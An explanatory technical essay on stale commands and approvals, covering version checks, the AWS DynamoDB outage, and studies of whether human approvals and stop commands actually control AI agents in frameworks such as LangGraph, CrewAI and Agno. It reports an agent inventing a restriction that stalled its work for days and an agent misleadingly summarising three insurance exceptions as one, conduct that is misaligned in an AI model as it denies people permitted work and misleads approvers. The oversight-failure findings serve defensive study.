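An action with several steps can go out of date after it starts, so the programmer has to choose points where stopping is safe and put a check at each of them. On the Therac-25, the operator's correction arrived partway through the set-up. If the routine had compared epochs before setting each magnet and again before enabling the beam, it would have found the correction and started over.

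### When a value changes and then changes back

If the controller ignored the numbers and checked only that the plant is in automatic mode, it would not detect that someone had changed the mode and then changed it back. Suppose the technician switches to manual at 14:05, moves most of the building's load onto chiller B, and returns the plant to automatic at 14:09. At 14:10 the mode is "automatic", as it was when the AI service made its decision, so the check passes and the controller shuts down chiller B, which now carries most of the load.

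Programmers call this the ABA problem because a value goes from A to B and back to A (the letters here stand for values, not chillers). Comparing values can show that the current value matches the earlier one, but not that nothing changed in between. Comparing epochs can, because an epoch only goes up. The epoch would have risen to 13 at 14:05 and to 14 at 14:09, and the waiting command would still carry 12.

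According to Burrows, Chubby keeps a checksum and a generation number for each file. The checksum is a number calculated from the file's contents that lets programs tell whether two files differ. If someone changes a file and then restores it, the checksum returns to its old value, but the generation number doesn't. If someone deletes a file and creates another with the same name, the new file gets a higher instance number, and requests from programs that had opened the old file fail. Web tags can have the same weakness as checksums, because a server that calculates them from a document's contents alone will issue the old tag again when the old contents return.

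Sometimes it is better to check the current value than the version. If an action requires only that chiller A be running now, an interruption an hour ago is irrelevant, and a version check would refuse the command needlessly. A value check also works for something like a temperature, whose version changes every few seconds and is therefore useless. For the chillers, it makes sense to use both an epoch to track who is in control and a direct check that chiller A is running before chiller B stops.

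### Expiry times and clocks

An expiry time is easier to add than a version number, because the sender and executor only need clocks that roughly agree. For example, IEC 60870-5-104, a protocol that control centres use to operate electricity substations, includes commands with a time tag, so a substation can discard a command that has taken too long to arrive. Otherwise, a command delayed in the network could be carried out after the operator has given up on it.

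An expiry time limits a command's age but doesn't detect changes. The technician took chiller A out of service only five minutes before the shutdown of B was due, so any expiry time long enough to let the command run at 14:10 would not have prevented the damage. A shorter one would cancel planned actions that were still correct. Expiry therefore works best as a backstop for when news of a change never reaches the executor.

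Clock errors can also make a system misjudge a command's age. If a substation's clock is a minute slow, every command looks a minute younger than it is, and the substation may accept one that it should discard. If the clock is fast, the substation may discard good commands. Kleppmann shows how a clock jump can break a lock in Redlock, an algorithm in which a client must obtain a lock from a majority of several servers. In his example, client 1 obtains the lock from three of five servers, A, B and C. The clock on C then jumps forward, so C treats the lock as expired and grants it to client 2, which also obtains it from D and E. Both clients now have a majority, so both hold the lock. Redlock's designer, antirez (2016), replied, and Kleppmann acknowledged some good points in the reply but kept his conclusion.

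Chubby relies on clocks for its leases, so a client assumes that its lease ends somewhat earlier than the server has recorded, to allow for message travel time and for clocks that run at different speeds. Burrows notes that this is safe only if the server's clock runs no more than a known amount faster than the client's. Fencing tokens and epochs don't require this assumption, because they depend on the order of events rather than on the time.

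### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outdated instruction disabled a large part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in its Northern Virginia region. The software that carried out the instruction had checked that it was current, but too early. AWS published its account in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Craig Howard, an engineer on the team responsible, added technical detail in a talk that December, and Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* provides a machine-made transcript.

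DynamoDB is a database service that AWS's customers use and that many of AWS's own services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. In each region, hundreds of load balancers spread requests across DynamoDB's servers, and software constantly adjusts which load balancers' addresses the DNS name returns. One component of this software, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, each try to apply the latest plan. AWS runs them in separate data-centre zones so that a failure in one can't stop the updates.

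A plan covers several endpoints (the names through which customers connect), and an Enactor works through them one at a time. Before starting, the Enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. On 19 October, one Enactor ran into unusual delays and had to retry several endpoints. According to Kazuya's transcript, the cause was a lock that made the Enactors take turns. Normally each Enactor would fail to get the lock about equally often, but this one failed several times in a row and fell further behind with each wait. Meanwhile, the Planner kept producing plans.

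The table below traces what happened to the main regional endpoint, with made-up plan numbers.

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor | Plan in use at the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than plan 109, and starts work | | 109 |
| 2 | Waits and retries at other endpoints | Applies plan 145 to every endpoint | 145 |
| 3 | Reaches the main endpoint and applies plan 110 | Starts deleting plans much older than 145 | 110 |
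| 4 | | Deletes plan 110 | None |

After step 4, lookups of the main endpoint's name returned no addresses, and new connections to DynamoDB failed from 11:48 PM Pacific time.

The next plan should have repaired this within moments, but a recovery feature blocked it. Whenever an Enactor applied a plan, it also updated a "rollback" record to point to the previously active plan, so that operators could return to it. Both changes had to succeed or neither would. Since the active plan no longer existed, the rollback record had nothing to point to, and every update failed. Engineers had to restore the records by hand, and many of their tools relied on the Enactor and so didn't work.

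#### Where a check would have stopped it

The first chance to prevent the outage was at step 3. The delayed Enactor's check had been correct when it ran, but AWS acknowledges that it was stale by the time the Enactor reached the main endpoint. The Enactor needed to repeat the comparison for each endpoint, as part of the write:

```
for each endpoint:
    in one indivisible step:
        if the plan in use is older than my plan:
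            apply my plan
        else:
            refuse
```

With plan 145 in use, plan 110 would have failed this test. The clean-up would then have deleted plan 110 harmlessly, because no endpoint was using it.

The Enactors' writes were already conditional on the lock, but they needed to check the plan's number. According to Kazuya's transcript, the lock was a DNS text record containing the holder's name and an expiry time. Each group of changes began by deleting the lock record in exactly the form the Enactor expected and then creating it again. If the record had changed, the whole group failed. Howard said this compare-and-swap worked properly. It established that only one Enactor was writing, but not that the Enactor had the newest plan. Fencing tokens issued with the lock wouldn't have helped, because the delayed Enactor had only just obtained the lock and would have had the highest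 token along with the oldest plan.

Step 4 was a second chance to prevent the failure. The clean-up chose which plans to delete by their age, assuming that no endpoint was using a plan that old, but that assumption was itself out of date. If the clean-up had deleted only unused plans, DynamoDB would have run on an old list of load balancers until the next update. Howard said that the team had considered that an older plan might briefly replace a newer one, and had accepted this because another update would soon follow. They hadn't expected a plan old enough for the clean-up to delete.

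A strict rule against older plans would need an exception, because operators sometimes want to return to an earlier plan on purpose. The rollback record existed for this reason. The simplest way to allow it is to reissue the old plan's contents as a new plan with the highest number. The operator's decision then counts as the latest one, and a delayed Enactor can't undo it.

#### From three hours to fourteen

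AWS identified the DNS records as the source by 12:38 AM and had restored them by 2:25 AM. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes, as the empty answers stored in their systems expired. That ended the original fault, but the disruption continued until 2:20 PM, and some customers' data-warehouse clusters stayed unavailable until the early hours of 21 October.

Part of the reason was that EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, lost many of its leases on physical machines. EC2 has to renew each lease every few minutes, and the renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. As a precaution, EC2 doesn't start new virtual servers on a machine without a lease, though virtual servers that were already running carried on. When DynamoDB recovered, EC2 had so many leases to re-establish that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers limited the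 incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which cleared their queues. EC2 had all its leases back by 5:28 AM, three hours after DynamoDB recovered. An expiry time that is long enough for one machine can be too short when thousands need renewal at once.

Outdated information caused trouble again later that morning. A system that monitors load balancers began checking new virtual servers before their network settings had arrived. The checks alternated between failing and passing, which led the automation to remove working capacity. Engineers switched off automatic removal at 9:36 AM and turned it back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered.

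#### What AWS has changed

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide while it worked on a fix. It could do this because DNS keeps serving the last plan when nothing updates it, and DynamoDB adds capacity well ahead of need. According to Kazuya's transcript, the team had fixed the race and validated the fix, partly with a formal model, by 22 October. It deployed the fix to the first region by 24 October and to all regions by 28 October, when the automation was running normally again. Neither the summary nor the talk explains how the repaired check works.

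In December, AWS was still working on a larger change, which divides DynamoDB into separate units called cells, each with its own DNS name and DNS management, so that a bad update would affect one cell instead of a region. AWS had already planned this before the outage, and it depends on customers updating the software they use to connect. Howard also said that most new DNS plans came from routine changes in capacity or traffic that could have waited hours. With fewer plans, the delayed Enactor would not have fallen so many versions behind. The team was considering a slow route for routine changes and a fast one for emergencies, but a route used only in emergencies would get little testing.

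For its other services, AWS promised a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove after failed checks, new tests of EC2's recovery process, and throttling based on queue length. Only the first, which is much like the cap on deletions that Reddit's autoscaler lacked, would directly limit the damage from an outdated decision.

### Changes and devices that a version check can't cover

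A version check catches only the changes that raise the version. If the technician stops chiller A with a switch on the machine and no sensor reports it, the plant's status stays at version 7 and the 14:10 command passes every test. Kung and Robinson's method likewise assumes that every program reads and writes through the database. Chubby's locks are advisory, so a program can change a locked file without acquiring the lock. Burrows explains that Google chose advisory locks partly so that administrators could access locked files without shutting down applications. This helps people who need to step in, but their changes may bypass the numbers that the automation uses to detect outdated commands.

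A web tag identifies one representation of a document. If a company offers the same invoice as a web page and as a data file, a client that checks the tag of one may not detect a change made through the other. *Semantic Validators for HTTP*, a draft by Jurkovikj, proposes a second kind of tag that identifies the underlying state, whichever format the client receives. Servers would have to adopt it.

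Many of the devices and servers that carry out commands can't check whether a command is out of date. A simple relay closes when it receives a voltage, and an ordinary mail server can't accept an instruction like "deliver this only if the calendar is still at version 7". The usual workaround is to put the check in the last piece of software before the device or server and block every other route to it. A command that becomes out of date in the short time between passing the check and arriving will still go ahead.

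When even that isn't possible, the remaining option is to wait. If a program fails while it holds a Chubby lock, Chubby can keep the lock unavailable for a while, so that any delayed requests from the failed program arrive before a new holder starts work. Burrows calls this imperfect, and Chubby limits the wait to one minute, which is shorter than the 90-second network delay at GitHub. A technician with an old machine can similarly switch off the automation and wait for any commands already sent to arrive before relying on the machine's state. The wait needs to cover the longest possible delay, which nobody knows on many networks, so it is safer to disconnect the power before anyone reaches into the machine.

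## When does a person's approval of an AI agent's action stop being valid?

A person's approval stops being a good reason to act when something she relied on changes. Software can detect such a change with a version check. If the decision came from a rule, software can apply the rule again, but it can't redo a person's judgement. For example, if an underwriter reads a file and agrees to insure a building, a program can't work out whether she would still agree after a new inspection report. It can only check whether the file has changed since she read it and, if so, send it back to her for a new decision.

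### Approval and allowance

This is why Bhadane and colleagues separate the approval, which stays on record for auditors, from the allowance, which lapses once any input to the decision changes.

The controller saves those inputs when it makes the decision. For each one it records what the item was, its value and the version that applied. The list includes the facts of the case, but also the thresholds, the rules on who may approve, earlier decisions, deadlines and the dates on which policies take effect. Every new event in the case goes into a log that software can add to but not edit, so each event has a fixed position. Bhadane and colleagues state their rule in words, but it is short enough to write out formally:

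```
R = the inputs the decision read
p = the log position at which the controller issued the allowance

the allowance holds at a later position q
    if and only if
no event at positions p + 1 to q changes anything in R
```

The table below applies this to their insurance claim, in which an agent may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review. The log positions and the phone number are invented.

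| Position | Event | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | An adjuster estimates the loss at $4,800 | None yet |
| 42 | The agent approves the payout | The controller issues one |
| 43 | The claimant changes her phone number | Still holds, because the decision didn't read the number |
| 44 | A revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200 | Lapses, because the decision read the amount |
| 45 | A senior reviewer approves the payout | The controller checks every requirement again and issues a new one |

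If the estimate had gone back to $4,800 at position 45, the old allowance would still have been void, because the event at position 44 stays in the log. This avoids the ABA problem, in which a value that changes and then changes back appears never to have changed. An allowance also ends when its deadline passes, but only if something writes the expiry to the log.

Just before the payment, the software that holds the bank credentials checks with the controller that the allowance is still current. As with other version checks, this works only if the check and the dispatch form one indivisible step, every payment goes through the controller, and every relevant change reaches the log in time.

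### Why a check of the current rules isn't enough

Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler system could catch the $7,200 estimate by comparing the claim with the $5,000 limit just before paying. But this check would miss the problem in their other example, an application to insure a commercial property.

A property has a total insured value of $8.2 million, so the insurer's rules require a senior underwriter's approval. Document-reading software records three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines. An AI agent reduces these to "one material issue" and recommends binding the policy, which would commit the insurer to the cover. A junior underwriter approves based on that summary. His approval is invalid from the start, because he lacks the authority and the summary contradicts the record. A senior underwriter then reviews all three exceptions and gives a valid approval. Before the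 insurer binds the policy, an inspection firm reports a fourth exception.

A permissions check would find nothing wrong, because the agent is allowed to use the binding tool and a senior underwriter's approval is on file. But the underwriter considered only three exceptions, and deciding whether the fourth matters takes judgement. The controller can detect the problem because the list of exceptions, which was one of the inputs to her decision, has since grown. It also keeps a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the record as she saw it, so an auditor can later establish what information she had.

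Like any check of recorded conditions, this one needs a complete list of those conditions. Bhadane and colleagues advise widening the list when nobody is sure what a decision depended on, which will often be the case when a person approved the action. The underwriter may have agreed partly because of a phone call with the broker, or because she knows the neighbourhood, and neither would appear in the log.

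The controller also cannot check whether the approver understood the case. It stores the agent's summaries separately from the facts and can flag a summary that contradicts them. But if a summary is consistent with the facts and still misleads the approver, the approval will look valid.

### What rechecking changed in 42 scripted cases

Bhadane and colleagues replayed their 42 hand-written cases through this controller and through another that evaluates each action only once. They had put failures into 27 of the cases and none into the other 15. The failure cases contained 28 actions. For five of those actions, somebody fixed the problem before dispatch. The other 23 should not have gone ahead, given the final facts.

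| | Judges once | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that should not have gone ahead but had an outside effect (of 23) | 15 | 1 |
| Proposed actions sent to a person (of 43) | 5 | 14 |
| Clean cases held unnecessarily (of 15) | 0 | 1 |

Both controllers stopped the other eight of the 23 actions, which were already faulty when the agent proposed them. The rechecking controller let through one bad effect, which came from the action whose facts changed after a valid dispatch.

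Of the 15 approvals that lapsed, the main issue was the approver's authority in three, which version of the rules applied in another three, and missing evidence in two. One involved a conclusion that the record didn't support, and another an action that the rules prohibited. The remaining five were out of date, with no more specific fault. A system that monitored only the facts of a case, such as the size of a claim, would therefore have missed some of these lapses.

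The team also tested a cruder check that treats any change to the case as relevant. It found the same 15 outdated approvals and needed only slightly more fresh decisions in the 42 cases, 23 instead of 19. In five extra cases, where 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed each pending allowance, the crude check made 74 fresh decisions and needlessly cancelled five allowances, while the selective check did neither. Because nobody has to list the right inputs in advance, the crude check is a reasonable choice for a file that few people touch, but it is a poor one for a busy account.

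Bhadane and colleagues wrote the lists of inputs themselves, so the selective check was unlikely to miss a dependency, and the other controller was designed without the ability to recheck. The fall from 15 bad effects to one shows little more than that rechecking beats not rechecking, which few people would dispute. The team says an ordinary policy check at dispatch could catch many of the same changes, but it didn't test one. Two of the four authors have e-mail addresses at runctrl.ai, a domain that matches the "runtime control" of the paper's title, so they may have a commercial interest in the idea.

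### How often the facts could change

The value of rechecking depends on how often the facts change between a decision and its execution. The best available figure shows only how often they could change. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) hand-labelled the 66 ordinary tasks that needed at least two tool calls in an existing test set for AI agents. The test set covers banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. In 56 of the 66 tasks, an early step read something, such as a calendar, that a later step assumed had not changed.

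About 85% of these tasks were exposed to a change. The labels record only that a change was possible, not how often an agent's actions go wrong. Most calendars don't change in the time an agent needs to read them and book a meeting. In the Slack tasks, the average gap between two dependent calls was 1.7 seconds.

Waiting for human approval can stretch the time between an agent reading the facts and acting on them to hours or days. Approval usually makes the action safer, but the wait also gives the facts far more time to change. An agent that pays a claim two seconds after reading the estimate hardly needs to recheck it, but it clearly should if the payment has waited over a weekend for a manager.

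### Whether the person's answer controls the action

Rechecking with a person is of little use if the system doesn't follow their answer. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the answer is followed in the model that chooses an action, the framework that pauses and resumes it, and the workflow that acts on the answer. The tests required that nothing the person rejected happen, and that everything they approved get done if it was still possible and its conditions still held. Both requirements are necessary because an agent that never acted would meet the first, and one that always acted would meet the second.

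#### The models

Three models, GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, each handled 100 simulated retail cases. Every case was run twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection, and the outcome was checked in the shop's records instead of relying on the model's account. None of the 300 rejected actions happened. The models also held back after 72 further rejections under pressure, for example when shipping was urgent. In 18 of those, the conversation still contained an older, broader consent, and the models followed the newer rejection.

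Of the 300 approvals, the models left seven unfinished. In one case, GPT-6.1-Sol carried out one approved action and then asked again about a second one the customer had already approved. In another, it found that an exchange involved a price difference and asked the customer to confirm. This second case counts as unfinished, but asking was arguably right, because the customer might not have agreed to the new price.

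The team chose cases likely to cause trouble, so these figures don't estimate everyday failure rates. With 100 rejections per model, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. Still, the models were clearly not the weakest part of the systems Deng and colleagues tested.

#### The workflows

The rejection failures occurred in n8n, a tool for connecting applications into automated workflows. Deng and colleagues ran publicly shared workflows with stand-ins for the outside services. In 59 of the workflows, they could compare approving an action with rejecting it, and four of those went ahead with the action after the person chose "Reject".

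Three of the four did not check the person's answer, so they sent a reply to a customer, queued a video for production and published a social media post whichever button the person pressed. The fourth followed its rejection path, but that path wrote "Approved" in the status field. Changing that to "Pending" fixed it. All four contained an approval step, so an inspection that only checked for one would have passed them.

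Four of 59 is 6.8%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 16.2%. That range may not apply to n8n workflows in general, because the team selected examples whose approval paths they could interpret.

#### The frameworks

Some agent frameworks had the opposite fault and lost approved work. Version 1.15.37 of CrewAI, an open-source framework, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. It had saved the approval and the business data, but when the pause interrupted parallel branches of work, or a step that chooses between branches, the scheduler no longer treated the approved step as pending. All 672 rejected actions stayed blocked. After the scheduling was repaired in a copy of the code, all 672 approved actions ran. The runs reused 42 tasks, so the 336 failures are better understood as one repeated fault than as a general failure rate of 50%.

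Google's Agent Development Kit lost approvals in another way. In each of three tasks, a person approved two cancellations. With every model and in every task, only one cancellation ran if both approvals came back in one reply, but both ran if the approvals came back separately. Every valid replay of proposals through OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph finished correctly.

Whether losing an approval is safer than ignoring a rejection depends on the action. Deng and colleagues imagine a military officer who approves the cancellation of two planned strikes and an agent that then cancels only one. The approved action is itself an override, so losing the approval leaves the other strike in the plan.

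#### Two bank transfers that should have stopped

The tests that bear most directly on outdated approvals used Agno, another open-source framework, in version 3.1.12, with simulated bank accounts.

In one test, the user approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. While the run was paused, another authorised payment went through, so the transfer would now break the condition. In all four runs of this test with each of the three models, the transfer still ran when the agent resumed.

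In the other case, the user approved a transfer. In the message that resumed the run, she withdrew that approval and approved a different transfer. Agno carried out the original transfer before the model had processed her message, again in all four runs with each model. In eight DeepSeek runs, the newly approved transfer didn't happen.

In both tests, the framework had stored the approval with the pending transfer, and nothing connected it to the account balance or the conversation. The user's withdrawal of approval was in the conversation history, but the stored approval was unchanged. A better model wouldn't have prevented the original transfer, because the transfer ran before the model had a turn. The tests cover only four cases of each kind, and the team had to adapt the set-up for DeepSeek and Claude. But the same result with three different models suggests that the framework is the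 cause.

### Checking again or resuming from a snapshot

Designers of approval systems disagree about what should happen after a person approves an action. One approach is to resume where the system stopped. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a commercial work-order system in which AI agents use 85 tools. The system checks each request's format, the agent's role, the records it may touch and the level of risk. If the risk is high, the system saves a snapshot of the request and asks a person to approve it. Once the person approves, the system restores the snapshot and continues from there.

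The snapshot ensures that the action that runs is the one the person approved, because the agent can't alter the amount or the recipient in the meantime. Pan and Hou call this "no parameter drift". But their design describes checks only before the wait. If an agent makes a request on Friday, loses access to a store's records on Saturday and gets approval on Monday, the request would apparently still run. The agent may also do other work while it waits, which could change the records the request depends on. Thirteen of the 85 tools reread the affected records after acting and compare the result with the agent's goal, which can reveal a mistake but not prevent it.

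*Faramesh* takes the other approach and evaluates the action again after the person approves it. It permits, defers or denies each action based on the action itself, the current policies and the current state of the system, which now includes the approval. In the company's own benchmark, none of 50,000 attempts to run an action under an outdated policy succeeded.

Recalculating the decision checks that the action complies with current rules, but it doesn't necessarily check that the approval is still valid. Suppose a policy permits binding an insurance contract if a senior underwriter has approved it. If she approves a file with three exceptions and a fourth is added later, her approval is still on record, so the policy would still permit binding the contract. To prevent this, the policy would have to tie her approval to the exceptions she saw.

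*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, software that keeps a tamper-evident record of what agents do on a person's own computer. After the person approves an action, PunkGo resubmits the original action and checks again that the agent is still active and still has permission for that target, because either may have changed during the wait. If the user has set a time limit, a request that isn't answered in time counts as rejected. PunkGo doesn't recheck the facts behind the approval, such as a price. Agents run commands or change files themselves and submit the results to PunkGo, so holding an action for approval prevents its effects only if the agent waits for the answer before acting.

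The most thorough recheck is in Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*. Their software maintains a graph of what the user has authorised, what the evidence shows and what follows from the two. Suppose a traveller sets a limit of $100 for a flight and the current fare is $80. The payment depends on both the fare and the limit, and the graph records which version of each it used. In outline, the method works like this:

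```
when an item changes:
    affected = the item and everything that depends on it,
               directly or through other items
    recalculate the affected items and update their versions
    drop any approval of an older version

just before dispatch:
    for each item used to authorise the action:
        if the item is unavailable or its version has changed:
            withhold the action
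    check permissions and business rules again
    carry out the original request
```

If the fare rises to $120, the payment loses its authority, but a booking for another passenger keeps its own. The graph also distinguishes three ways authority can pass from one item to the next. Some consequences inherit it automatically. Others have it only within a limit, as with the fare. A few need separate approval, because a person can agree to an action without realising what they will lose. For example, a traveller who pays for a $348 flight with a $500 certificate that gives no change must approve both the payment and the loss of the remaining $152.

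The graph method keeps the original request and its details, so it also has the benefit of the snapshot. A system can freeze the action so that the agent can't alter it, while still checking whether the facts behind it have changed. The graph method, too, needs a complete list of dependencies.

### What it costs to ask again

Every repeated request takes a person's time, and if she doesn't answer, work she wanted done may not happen. Wang and colleagues tested this by limiting how many questions the approver would answer. In each case, the user's permissions or the evidence changed before a recorded action was due. The table gives the share of cases that ended correctly and without an unsafe action.

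| Response to a change | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the old approval | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Discard the approval and start again | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Cancel all existing authority | 37.5% | 58.3% | 79.2% |
| Cancel and ask only for what changed | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |

Reusing old approvals led to unsafe actions in 702 cases. Starting again led to none, but with four answers available it never carried out an action. Its 25% score must therefore come from cases where the right outcome was to do nothing. Counting only unsafe actions would have made it look perfect.

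Wang and colleagues built these cases to exercise their own selective method, and fixed rules supplied the answers. They also ran more natural tests, with a language model playing the customer in 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. Across three acting models, the number of tasks with an unsafe action fell from 75 to 8 out of 492. On the airline tasks, they also tested a version that cancelled all authority after every change and asked for everything that was missing. It had 4, 4 and 10 unsafe tasks with the three models, compared with 0, 4 and 2 for the selective method. The counts are small, but there is no sign in them that asking fewer questions made the agents less safe.

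Agents can also be too cautious without anyone asking them to be. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had six AI systems look after simulated household and work matters for 60 days. Of the 1,936 classified failures, 18.9% came mainly from restrictions that the agent had imposed on itself. One agent had a request rejected and saved this as a requirement to wait for another record. The rejection contained no such requirement, but the agent was still waiting days later. A refusal therefore needs a clear scope, as an approval does, and can become outdated when the reason for it disappears.

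In the replay by Bhadane and colleagues, there were nine more requests to people and 14 fewer bad effects. But almost two-thirds of the cases contained a failure, and a real office would have far more clean ones. Suppose that 10 approvals in 1,000 become outdated, and that the controller needlessly holds one clean case in 15, as it did in the replay. It would then hold about 66 sound actions along with the 10 bad ones. These rates are only illustrative, since the first is invented and the second comes from a single case. But an approver who finds that most repeat requests are pointless may well start clicking "yes" without reading them, and the recheck would then no longer prevent bad actions. None of these teams measured how real approvers respond, and Bhadane and colleagues say that the burden on reviewers still has to be measured in live use.

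Software can reasonably recheck every action because a check takes very little time. The median decision in *Faramesh*'s benchmark took 2.2 milliseconds. Deciding when to interrupt a person is harder, and should depend on how much harm an outdated action could do. Rereading a file before committing to an $8.2 million property takes a few minutes and could prevent a large loss. For a $20 refund that the shop can recover, the interruption may cost more than the mistake. When an allowance lapses, Bhadane and colleagues' controller pauses and decides again, even if the action is reversible. That is probably stricter than necessary for small, reversible actions.

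Approvers can also avoid many repeat requests by approving a range instead of a single figure. In the clean case that the controller held unnecessarily, the amount had changed but stayed within the same approval limit. If the approver had agreed to "anything up to $5,000", the approval would have covered the new amount. When a value leaves the range, the new request can be short. In the flight example, the traveller would see that the fare is now $120, $20 over her limit, and decide only whether to raise the limit for that booking.

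## Why can an AI agent keep acting after it has been told to stop?

An AI agent consists of a language model that chooses actions and ordinary software that carries them out. An instruction to stop can reach the model too late, or it can stop the model while the software finishes actions it has started.

### How an agent runs

A language model only produces text, so it can't issue a refund itself. The software around it, called a framework or harness, does this by running tools, which are functions such as "send this e-mail". Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, describe a harness as software that coordinates calls to the model and the tools, manages the agent's state, and handles policy checks and approvals. In outline, it works like this:

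```
repeat:
    send the conversation so far to the model
    if the model requests no tools:
        show its reply and finish
    for each tool it requests, often all at once:
        if the tool needs approval, pause and ask a person
        run the tool
    add the results to the conversation
```

Suppose a shop's agent is handling a complaint. In one reply, the model requests a $90 refund and an e-mail telling the customer that the refund is on its way. The shop requires a manager's approval for refunds but not for e-mails.

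A manager who types "stop" into the chat only adds a message to the conversation. The model can't read it until the framework next calls the model, and by then the tools from the current step have usually finished. Some frameworks hold new messages until the whole run ends, which is probably what happened to the stop messages in the OpenClaw case. Once the model reads the message, it can normally only stop requesting tools. It can't recall an e-mail that a tool is already sending, and it may misunderstand whether "stop" refers to the refund or to the whole job. Researchers have long studied whether AI systems might learn to resist an off-switch, but Khan points out that a framework can let actions through even when the model accepts every stop.

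An agent framework can enforce a stop regardless of what the model understands or requests, either by ending the loop or by waiting at an approval gate. Frameworks typically offer approval gates, a way to cancel a run, and timeouts. In *Stop Means Stop*, a July 2026 preprint, Khan tested how well these controls work in six open-source frameworks.

### What a stop should guarantee

Khan turned the four expectations mentioned earlier into test conditions: no action that needs approval takes effect while a person is deciding, a rejected action never takes effect, resuming a run doesn't repeat any actions, and no further action takes effect once the caller (the person or program that started the run) is told that the run has stopped.

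No framework promises all four conditions in a formal specification, so Khan infers them from the names of the controls and from the documentation. LangGraph, for example, describes its approval feature as a way to "pause graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow stops, not just one branch. He therefore calls the failures a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves open whether each one is a bug. The conditions are also a minimum, since an agent could meet all four and still act on a stale approval.

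Khan's tests use no language model. Each is a small workflow in which plain functions stand in for the agent's steps, and an "action" is a line that a function writes to a log, which shows when each action happened and how many times. Before each test he defined what would count as a failure, and he got the same results in at least three separate computing environments. He is the paper's only author and also built the product it recommends, so it would be valuable for someone independent to repeat the tests. The framework tests should be fairly easy to repeat, because they need neither a model nor a paid account.

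### Another action runs during an approval pause

In the shop, the framework starts the refund and the e-mail together. The refund waits at its approval gate while the e-mail goes out. The manager then rejects the refund, but the customer has already been told in writing to expect it.

Khan reproduced this kind of failure in all five implementations that ask for approval before acting. These implementations organise parallel work in different ways, including events, messages between components, and several tool calls in one model reply, so a bug in one product doesn't explain the failure.

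He located the boundary most precisely in LangGraph, which runs a workflow in steps. Everything that is ready runs together in one step, and the next step begins when that one has finished. He generated 1,000 random workflows of three to eight parts, each with one approval gate and up to three actions, and recorded which actions ran while approval was pending.

| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
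|---|---|
| On another branch, in the same step as the gate | 577 of 577 |
| On another branch, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

LangGraph's pause therefore takes effect only at the end of the current step. A manager couldn't stop a parallel action by responding faster, because the action finishes before the framework lets anyone reject it. In one demonstration, the parallel action was a real web request, which reached a local server 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

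The same figures suggest a simple precaution, which is for the shop's programmers to place the e-mail behind the refund's gate so that it waits for the manager. This slows the workflow, and it works only where programmers set the order of the steps in advance, not where a model decides which tools to request together.

### An action repeats when the agent resumes

A framework that pauses for an hour to wait for an answer can't keep everything running, so it saves the run's state and restores it when the answer arrives. LangGraph does this by rerunning the interrupted part of the workflow from the beginning. If that part charges a customer's card and then asks whether to ship the goods, answering "yes" causes the card to be charged again.

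Both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph do this, as its documentation describes. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK keep a record of completed work and didn't repeat the action. LangGraph also doesn't rerun parts that have finished. In the 1,000 random workflows, the part containing the gate restarted every time, but each completed action happened only once. Moving the card charge into a separate part, before the one that asks for approval, should therefore prevent the second charge.

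Even then, a crash can cause an action to be repeated. Khan reported a LangGraph fault in which the software saves a finished task's results and the next checkpoint in no fixed order. If the program crashes between the two saves, it may or may not run the task again, depending on the machine. Several other developers reproduced the repeated action on different operating systems.

### An action lands after a cancellation or a timeout

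Suppose the manager presses "cancel" while the e-mail tool is waiting for the mail server. The screen shows that the run has stopped, but the e-mail goes out a second later.

Whether an action continues after cancellation depends on how the programmer wrote the tool. Python can interrupt an asynchronous function while it is waiting for something, but it has no comparable way to interrupt an ordinary function in a separate thread, where frameworks usually run blocking tools. The framework can stop waiting for the thread and report the run as cancelled while the thread carries on. In Khan's tests, every Python framework let actions from these threaded tools go through. Asynchronous tools stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where he tested them. In JavaScript, even asynchronous tools kept going, because the language can't interrupt an asynchronous operation once it has begun. An operator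 can't tell from the cancel button which kind of tool is running.

Timeouts raise the same problem and add another risk, because programs often retry after a timeout. If the first attempt was just slow, the customer gets two refunds.

The frameworks differ most on this point. OpenAI's Agents SDK doesn't let programmers set a timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, which at least makes the limitation visible. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the late action has finished and taken effect, so the caller waits past the deadline. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program. The action took effect after that program had reported a timeout.

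| Framework | Parallel action runs during approval | Action repeats on resumption | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a thread | Yes |
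| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a thread | No |
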